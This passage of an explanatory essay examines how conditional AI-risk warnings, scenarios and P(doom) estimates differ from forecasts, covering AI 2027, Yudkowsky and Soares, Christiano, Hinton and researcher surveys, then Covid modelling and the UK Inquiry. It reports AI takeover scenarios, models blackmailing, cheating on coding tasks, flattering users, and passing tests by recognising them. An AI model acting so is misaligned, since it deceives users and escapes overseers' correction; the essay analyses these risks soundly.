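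They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If that happened and everyone lived, the book's condition would not have been met, so, as with the repaired dam, the outcome would not show whether the prediction was right. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* drops this condition when it says the two men believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines", which will inevitably kill everyone. The claim that such machines would kill everyone is close to their view, but they don't think building them is inevitable. The book's summary, which BroBible's *Scientists Warn 'Everyone, Everywhere' Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes, says that "it's not too late to change course".

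Yudkowsky and Soares give only a loose forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. According to BroBible, they think it could come in two or five years and would be surprised if it took more than 20. Someone could check that forecast in the 2040s. If superintelligence still didn't exist by then, they would have been wrong about the timing, but their claim about what happens if someone builds it would remain untested. The blog Bayesian Investor complains that their book isn't forceful enough about how soon the danger might come, but also credits it with avoiding overconfidence about the timing.

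### The fork in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, describes a fictional scenario month by month. An American company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming in early 2027. China steals its leading model, and the race between the two countries intensifies. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks a memo about it to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down.

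The story then has two endings. In the race ending, the company carries on, and the AI builds a successor that shares its goals and is superintelligent by the end of 2027. The successor spends two years building up a robot economy and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, and humans survive.

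*AI 2027* states that its "goal is predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not a recommendation. Its authors considered the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explains that they wrote a second ending partly to show what success might look like and partly so that readers wouldn't think they were more confident of disaster than they were. They tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope" and the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario.

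The story up to the vote is a forecast, and anyone can score its dated claims as the dates pass. The endings describe what would follow from each decision. If a real company slowed down in 2027 and all went well, the race ending would not be a failed prediction. But the authors' forecast that people would probably choose to race would have failed.

Many of the details are unlikely to come true, as the authors knew. Lifland put the chance that an AI would end up with the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also explains why they couldn't simply write down the most likely event at each step. If there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary, the best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is

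1 − 0.97^33 ≈ 63%

A story made up of only the most likely events would probably be too dull, so a critic who lists odd details that never happened shows little unless those details affected the larger course of events.

### How the dated predictions have done

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), found most of the descriptive predictions on schedule and estimated that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace.

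| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate of $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its US rivals | 0–2 months ahead |
| AI agents impress in demonstrations but struggle to gain wide use | Broadly correct |

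The pace can be turned into new dates. The scenario places the leap from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months to 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

and would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow as well, which moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

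The team got 65% by averaging the predictions by category, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. A simple mean of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The team also found that coding ability, measured by how long a task AI can complete, had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of its forecasting model. Growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

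By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the team had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where the result had been poor. The team also judged the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". China's government had not, as far as the team knew, merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario.

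Self-grading has obvious limits, though the team published a spreadsheet of its measurable predictions. The descriptive predictions are easier to grade generously. A reader commenting on the February post pointed out that the scenario had AI companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often.

### A date that moved

Many readers took the title as a confident prediction for 2027. When the team began writing, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match top experts at almost any mental task, by that year. By publication he had moved this median to 2028. The team kept 2027 because they considered it one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecaster also gives some weight to much later dates.

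Kokotajlo's median then moved to about 2030, although Lifland says Kokotajlo still considered 2028 or 2029 the most likely year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an earlier milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's forecasts moved slightly earlier again over the summer.

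In the summer update, the team also admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The team says its dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. This makes them conditional projections, so a government pause that delayed AGI wouldn't count against them. A pause would be a weaker defense of the 2025 forecasts, because the forecasters hadn't agreed on that condition.

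The team has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which people do intervene. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI development and verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. If governments adopted that plan, someone would probably say that AI 2027 had been wrong by 13 years.

### Three meanings of "by default"

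Writers on AI risk often say that catastrophe will happen "by default". Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes) defines the phrase as "in the absence of specific countermeasures". Others use it without defining it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), for example, calls losing control "the default outcome" of building superhuman AI.

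Like "business as usual" in climate research, "by default" can refer to different futures. It can mean a future in which nobody does any safety work beyond the obvious. It can mean one in which people continue their current safety effort, which is close to Karnofsky's question elsewhere on Cold Takes about where the ship is "pointed at right now". Or it can mean the future the writer expects. Someone might think catastrophe is 60% likely with only obvious precautions, 30% likely with today's effort, and 15% likely overall because they expect the effort to grow. That person could say "catastrophe by default" and mean the 60%, while a listener takes it as a forecast that catastrophe is probable.

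In her summary, Cotra calls AI takeover "the best-guess default absent specific efforts to prevent it", and a hurried reader could easily remember "best guess" but forget the condition.

Today's level of effort also changes over time. If companies routinely used methods in 2030 that Cotra considered exceptional in 2022, a writer in 2030 could include them in the default. The warning would sound the same but assume more countermeasures. Emissions scenarios, by contrast, keep their original numbers even after researchers replace them with new scenarios.

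Suppose powerful AI arrives, companies have done somewhat more safety work than in 2022, and no takeover follows. A critic can read "by default" as the expected outcome and call the warning false, while a defender can read it as no extra safety work at all and credit any new test or policy with preventing disaster. To settle this for Cotra's argument, one can compare what companies did with her list of obvious precautions. If they had done nothing beyond that list and her other two assumptions had held, the outcome would be evidence against her argument but wouldn't refute it, because she said only that takeover was more likely than not.

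People may talk about defaults because the details are so hard to predict. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to his own reluctance to model the years between today's AI and superintelligence. A writer who describes a default can leave out how governments and companies will react, much as Report 9 left out people's own precautions.

### Verdicts on the warnings

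News coverage around January 2026 treated the later dates as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" in this and other articles, including the suggestion that it had once been confident about 2027.

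The headline was right that Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and it was fair to report this. He had changed his forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, but he hadn't changed his mind about what it would do if people raced to build it. The team also shares the blame for the confusion, since they put the year in the title. Lifland concedes that the title led people to focus on the date more than they had expected.

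BroBible notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". As BroBible reports it, that prediction had a date and no condition, and it failed. The failure is a reason to be wary of Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligence built with current techniques would be safe.

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, come closer to testing the book's argument. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, yet hardly anyone catches an AI plotting to kill everyone, which is what they say "Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". They are judging the theory by present-day systems, to which the book's condition doesn't apply.

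None of these critics identifies a warning's condition, checks whether it was met and then compares the warning with the outcome. Nobody could do that yet for Cotra's argument or the book, because no existing AI is powerful enough to meet their conditions.

### Can such a warning fail?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* mainly objects that if the book's argument were wrong, people couldn't find out in time. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence, rather than demanding the superintelligence itself as proof. Without any such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They are not neutral, since their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world, but the demand is reasonable.

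Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems, such as models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. They say this fits their theory that AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human. But a reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a superintelligence with human vices could also be dangerous.

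The two sides also disagree about what good behaviour proves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss anybody's kindness this way. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison works against someone who treats friendliness as a sign of hidden malice, but less well against the claim that friendliness tells us little either way, because nobody selected the coworker for looking kind.

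Cotra anticipated this dispute in 2022. If safety training works, she wrote, researchers will find bad behaviour in weaker models, train it out and eventually stop finding any. They will see the same thing if models learn to recognise and pass the tests. The good behaviour they observe is about equally likely under either theory, so it shouldn't make anyone more or less worried about the danger.

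Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the warnings by arguing that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in experiments, people dismiss the experiments as artificial. A commenter on *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, an essay making a similar charge about earlier warnings, rejects the charge but concedes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive with some bold near-term predictions that came true. Without them, the commenter says, the book was unfalsifiable only in the weak sense that applies to "almost every book about almost everything". AI 2027 did make bold near-term predictions, but they mostly test its view of how fast AI will progress, which could be right even if its view of the danger is wrong.

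Much of the disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from smaller failures. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage when AI can sometimes resist control but cannot take over, and developers can find and fix problems. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers fixed problems this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think fixes that work on weak systems may fail on the first one strong enough to take over, and that there will be no second attempt.

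A decisive experiment would give a model a real chance to take over, which nobody can safely do. Researchers can stage a fake chance, but a clever model might notice. In a footnote, Cotra gives an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model waits to try to take over until someone factors an extremely large number. That will probably happen one day, but it would take too much computation to stage in a test.

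Researchers can still test individual steps of the argument. One step is that models learn to cheat when cheating earns more reward. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues accept this kind of cheating as a real and continuing risk, but they reject the inference from cheating on a coding task to seizing power.

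## Numerical estimates of AI catastrophe

Many people who warn about AI estimate the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, which researchers informally call P(doom). A number sounds more exact than "by default", but it can refer to any of the same three futures. It is a forecast only if it accounts for whatever safety effort people will in fact make, rather than assuming no further effort or the present effort.

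### Two ways to reach 20%

Suppose Anna and Ben each say there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years. They both put the chance that nobody responds seriously to the danger at 0.2. Anna thinks that AI would then almost certainly cause a catastrophe, with a probability of 0.9, but that a serious response would cut the risk to 0.025. Ben thinks the risk is 0.2 whatever anybody does. The formula used for the dam gives the same total for both:

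Anna: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20

Ben: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20

Anna and Ben would both appear in a list of P(doom) estimates at 20%. If governments could guarantee a serious response, Anna's estimate would fall to 2.5% and Ben's would not change. That guarantee should therefore be worth a great deal to Anna and nothing to Ben.

People who agree about AI but disagree about politics can also give very different totals. Someone who accepts both of Anna's conditional figures but thinks there is a 0.8 chance that nobody responds gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.725.

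### Toby Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. He put the risk from all causes at one in six.

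Ord's figures are forecasts, and he took more care than most to say so. He wrote that they "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, which he defined as concern and spending staying at their current levels. He thought the higher figures would mislead readers, because people would probably respond as the dangers grew.

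He also estimated the total risk under business as usual at roughly one in three, compared with one in six given the response he expected from humanity. He did not split his AI estimate in this way. If the AI risk also doubled under business as usual, it would be one in five, but the ratio could easily differ between AI and, say, engineered pandemics.

Ord's one in ten estimate also accounts for the chance that nobody builds very powerful AI this century. He started from what he took to be the general view of experts, that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task in that time. If all the risk comes from such systems, the chance of catastrophe once they exist is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so quoting one in ten as the risk of building them halves Ord's estimate.

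The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several ways AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but says it is unclear whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers all of them or only some.

### Paul Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, published a detailed set of estimates in 2023. They show how much a P(doom) depends on what counts as doom. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents some of the estimates in a diagram.

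| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
| Any AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in any of these or other ways | 46% |

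Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dictatorship. The 46% and the estimates of mass death cover the ten years after people build powerful AI. A journalist could honestly report his P(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Christiano also warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another, without having learned anything new. He gave no separate figures for strong and weak responses to the risk.

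In November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He found it hard to say how high the risk was, but put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, which would lower the risk, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high.

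The coin-flip estimate is therefore P(D|N), where N means that developers go as fast as they can. Christiano gave no number for P(D|R) or for the chance of a slowdown. If someone thought governments had an even chance of slowing AI down, and that a slowdown would cut the risk to 20%, their forecast would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 35%.

Some coverage obscured this distinction. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, opened by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so. Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless course, over three years. Wilkins quoted the condition correctly a few lines later.

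On a podcast the following week, Christiano put the chance of a takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (transcript in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that significantly slowed them down. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) uses the right figure in its headline, because the 10% already allows for some chance of precautions, though Christiano was vaguer than "about 10%" suggests.

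These figures fit together fairly well. If the risk of a takeover at full speed were the same every year, a 50% chance over three years would mean about 21% a year:

1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.21

Christiano thought that much of the risk came after the first year, so his full-speed figure for the first year should be lower than this but still above 10%. If a takeover would require superintelligence, the figure can't exceed one in three.

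One remark in the lectures has a probability hidden in it. Christiano said that the likeliest cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident", and Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, compared this with heart disease, cancer and injuries. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada, at roughly a quarter of deaths. For an AI accident to overtake it, the probability p of dying in one must satisfy

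p > 0.25 × (1 − p)

which means p must be more than 20%. This remark had no "if" attached, so it implies that Christiano's forecast of death from AI, with likely responses included, is above 20% over the lifetimes of the people in the audience.

That is higher than in 2023, when he put the chance that most humans would die because of AI at 20% at most, assuming people had built it. Christiano has clearly become more worried. In September 2026 he wrote that there was "a meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). On the podcast he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But comparing the old 22% with the new coin flip exaggerates the change, because the 22% was his overall expectation and the coin flip applies only if developers race.

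### Geoffrey Hinton's 10%

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has many times given estimates of "10%" or "20%", but for different outcomes and periods. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reported his estimate as a 10–20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. According to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton told an interviewer that there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings".

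In September 2026 the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate". A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), adds that he said nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, but that 1% would be foolish. He had previously thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, and now thought it might be ten or less.

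If the risk is spread evenly over time, 10–20% over 30 years is only 3.5–7% per decade. So if Hinton was endorsing 10% for the next ten years, he had raised his estimate considerably, even though the percentage was the same or lower.

None of these reports explains what response Hinton assumed. He has called for global regulation and expects countries to cooperate eventually, though perhaps too late. His 10% could be the risk after allowing for that cooperation or the risk without it.

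An analogy Hinton used in October points to the second reading. He told The Guardian that you wouldn't get in a car if somebody told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over. The 10% is the chance of an accident if you take the ride, so staying home safely wouldn't make the warning false. Hinton was also trying to keep people from taking the risk with AI. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reported that he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain it.

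Hinton was answering Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In September, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) had covered Huang's attack on predictions of AI doom. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Huang had said that Hinton's predictions were all wrong and that the number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen.

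Huang has a point about the research, since Hinton calls the numbers gut feelings. But no estimate of extinction over the coming decades could have turned out wrong by 2026. Hinton has made at least one prediction that did fail. In 2016, he said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and it didn't, which is a reason to doubt his timing.

Hinton's reply is not entirely satisfactory either. If he only means that the risk is serious, then 5% or 30% would do just as well, and people shouldn't treat 10% as a measurement. He does rule out 1%, though, which he says would be foolish.

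### What the surveys asked

The figures most often quoted for AI researchers as a group come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked each respondent one of three versions of the question about catastrophe.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer |
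|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% |
| The first version, "within the next 100 years" | 5% |

The second answer should not be higher than the first, yet the median doubled. If people fail to control an advanced AI system and it causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the first question covers everything in the second and more. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. Naming a particular cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, an effect that psychologists have often found. People also like round numbers. If many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

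None of the three versions mentions what people will do about the danger. One researcher might answer 5% after allowing for decades of safety work, and another might answer 5% for AI as people built it in 2023. The median combines their answers as if they were to the same question.

Grace and colleagues were more careful when they asked how soon AI would match humans. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the answers are conditional projections. A war or a global ban on AI research would break the condition. Wording mattered even more for these questions. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that they could do the same for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second milestone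 should arrive no later than the first. The 69-year gap between two nearly equivalent questions suggests that the answers about extinction could also have been quite different with other wording.

### A study that gave each branch its own figure

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided much of this confusion in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Between December 2024 and February 2025, its researchers surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with very strong records on short-term questions. They asked about a narrower disaster than doom, a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. They also asked for separate probabilities under different conditions.

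| Condition | Experts' median risk per year | Same risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same AI ability, with safeguards added | 0.4% | 4% |

The last column assumes a constant yearly risk, so 1.5% a year becomes 1 − 0.985^10 ≈ 14% over ten years. The safeguards in the third row combined mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders with restrictions meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from AI models.

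The table shows that the typical expert thought AI would multiply the risk by five and that safeguards would remove most of the increase. If it had given only a single figure of, say, 0.8%, readers could not have seen either judgement, and a later critic could not have known which scenario to score.

The condition in the second row is specific enough to check. Most of the experts thought that AI wouldn't reach the virologists' level on the test until after 2030, but SecureBio, which developed the test, worked with the institute and found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already had. The experts' forecast about AI progress therefore failed within months, while their estimate of the risk that would follow remained untested. The failed forecast is a reason to worry more, because by the experts' own figures the world had moved from the first row of the table to the second, or to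 the third if governments and companies adopted the safeguards.

The estimates have weaknesses. Nobody has enough data on epidemics of this kind to show whether 0.3% is a good baseline, and the experts had to guess how much success on a written test would help someone in a real laboratory. They also badly underestimated AI progress, so they may have misjudged its effects too. Each figure is a group median, so the difference between two figures isn't necessarily the change any one expert expected.

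### Ten years without a catastrophe

If AI causes no catastrophe in the decade after a serious response to the risk, that decade would not test an estimate of what would happen without a response, just as a repaired dam doesn't test a warning about the unrepaired one. It would test a forecast of what will actually happen, but only weakly if the forecast was a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Consider a pessimist who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the decade and an optimist who gives 1%. The pessimist expected a quiet decade with a probability of 0.90 and the optimist with a probability of 0.99. A bystander who began by trusting them equally should now be

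0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

sure that the optimist was right. The quiet outcome was only 1.1 times as likely on the optimist's view. It would take 31 such decades, each independent of the others, to make the bystander 95% sure.

Forecasters usually test probability estimates by collecting many predictions. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 1,000 days, it should rain on about 100 of them. Nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence 1,000 times, and scoring a single event tends to reward whoever gives the lowest number. Even if the true risk is 10%, the optimist will get the better score nine times out of ten, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts in the remaining case.

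A higher probability over a shorter period is easier to test. Christiano's estimate implies a 50% chance that three years of full-speed development would pass without an AI takeover, while a sceptic who puts the risk at 2% would expect this with 98% probability. After three such years, a bystander who started evenly split between them should be 66% sure that the sceptic is right. If developers kept racing for ten years without a takeover, the bystander should be about 90% sure, because Christiano's estimate, continued at the same rate, implies only a 10% chance of that outcome. Even then, Christiano might have been wrong about how soon superintelligence would arrive but right about the danger once it did. If governments slowed development down, his estimate would go untested, because it assumes full speed.

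Ord's estimate, at the other extreme, is one in ten over a century, or about 1% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. It probably isn't, but if it were, a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence against the estimate.

Anna and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe during the decade at 20%, and each also gave separate estimates for the cases where people respond to the risk and where they don't. A decade without a catastrophe helps a bystander judge between their forecasts only if the bystander knows those separate estimates and whether people responded.

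| A quiet decade in which… | Probability for Anna | Probability for Ben | Bystander's trust in Ben, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody responded | 0.10 | 0.80 | 89% |
| people responded seriously | 0.975 | 0.80 | 45% |
| the bystander doesn't know whether people responded | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |

Anna thought that inaction would almost certainly be fatal, but she also expected a response to work. If nobody responded and there was no catastrophe, she was very probably wrong. If people did respond, a decade without catastrophe slightly favours her, though someone who remembered only her 0.9 would score her as badly wrong.

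People can also learn from events short of a catastrophe. Ord points out that one in a hundred and one in ten are closer than they look, because it doesn't take much evidence to move from one to the other. Moving from odds of 1:99 to 1:9 takes evidence that is 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. An AI system caught in a serious attempt to seize power might well be evidence of that strength. If researchers looked hard for such attempts in very capable systems and found none, that could be stronger evidence of safety than the quiet decade, provided the systems couldn't tell when someone was watching.

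## How the condition gets lost and when it is a fair defence

Most people who hear about a projection hear the number without the condition. In the cases from epidemiology and climate science, people usually dropped the condition in small steps, and few of them seem to have meant to mislead anyone.

### From the paper to the verdict

The condition can get lost because of how the original paper is worded. Report 9, by Ferguson's team, states the condition in one sentence and uses "we predict" in the next, so a reader who copies only the second sentence ends up with an unconditional forecast.

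A news report leads with the largest number, as most headlines did with the CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases. The condition may still appear further down, where fewer people read it. Cautious wording in the headline may not help much. Teigen and Filkukova (2013), in *Can > will*, found that predictions of what "can" happen tend to be extreme, yet people consider them probable. Someone who reads that cases "could" reach 1.4 million may expect about that many.

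Next, a label replaces the assumption. "Business as usual" is easier to write than "no climate policy, 12 billion people and nearly ten times as much coal", but it leaves out what readers need to judge how likely the scenario is. Other researchers reuse the figure under its label, as the South Korean study did when it treated RCP8.5 as the result of current emissions continuing. By then, many people using the figure have probably never looked at the paper it came from.

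Later still, someone compares the number with the outcome. AIER did this with Report 12, and academics do it too. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* states that two influential Covid models, one of them Imperial's, "turned out to have wildly exaggerated key outcomes such as daily death rates". That sentence omits what people did in response. Imperial's suppression scenarios, which were closest to British policy, projected too few deaths.

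*A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* suggests that people make this comparison so readily because they aren't used to thinking that their own reaction to a forecast can change the outcome. They are most familiar with weather forecasts, and how they react to those has no effect on the weather.

Experts' actual forecasts for Covid were quite different from what critics remember. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other people for four numbers describing the epidemic's impact by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. The experts did better than the public, including its most numerate members, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic.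 The figure that made experts look alarmist was a projection for a Britain in which nobody reacted.

### What ministers made of the scenarios

The condition also got lost inside government. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In her November 2025 report on political decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, she concluded that British ministers "failed to grasp the distinction between model-based forecasts and scenario modelling".

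Her example comes from autumn 2020, when the government used several "reasonable worst-case scenarios" drafted by modellers in its public argument for a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for failed predictions. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that the scenarios "were not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions".

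Ministers did get help. SPI-M-O wrote documents explaining the main concepts, and two of its modellers worked part-time with the government's Covid-19 Taskforce. But some ministers struggled with much simpler ideas. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary in June 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand".

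Hallett wants governments to prepare a training module on modelling that they can give to ministers and officials when an emergency begins. That might help, though the explanatory documents evidently didn't do enough, and ministers have little time for lessons in the first weeks of an epidemic. Andrew Morris, who chaired Scotland's Covid advisory group, told the Inquiry that governments often prefer "a single best prediction", and training may not change that. A minister who wants one number and receives four scenarios will be tempted to pick one and treat it as the answer.

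Experts also disagree about what the terms mean. Hallett defines a reasonable worst case as the worst that could realistically happen without any countermeasures. Marc Baguelin's example in *Redefining pandemic preparedness* instead assumes a weak response, in which people comply poorly with the measures and few get vaccinated. A minister who had learned one definition could badly misread a scenario based on the other.

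### The Inquiry's own 23,000

The Inquiry then presented a modelled estimate as fact in its report's Executive Summary. It wrote that "modelling has established" that if England had locked down on or just after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than it did, deaths up to 1 July "would have been reduced by 48%", or about 23,000. In the main text it had been more careful, writing that this was "estimated" and that an earlier lockdown "could have" had such an effect. The caution was also missing from the press release, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), which has "modelling shows". News coverage included the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

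The 48% came from a model by Ferguson's group at Imperial, which Edward Knock and colleagues published in Science Translational Medicine in 2021. They estimated that earlier action could have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400. That interval implies a saving of between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives, even if all the model's assumptions were right.

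On 19 February 2026 Ed Humpherson, the head of Britain's statistics regulator, wrote to the Inquiry about the Executive Summary. In his letter, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, he objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstate how certain the estimate is. He also raised a problem beyond the wording, which was that the model moved two sets of measures a week earlier, the voluntary ones of 16 March as well as the lockdown. Ferguson had confirmed this to the regulator.

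| | Official advice to reduce contact | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
| What the model simulated | 9 March | 16 March |
| What the Inquiry described | No change mentioned | 16 March or just after |

In the simulation, people have already been following official advice for a week when the lockdown begins, but in the Inquiry's version they have not. The earlier advice would therefore have saved some of the 23,000, and an earlier lockdown alone would probably have saved fewer people. Neither the regulator nor the Inquiry gave a figure for the lockdown alone.

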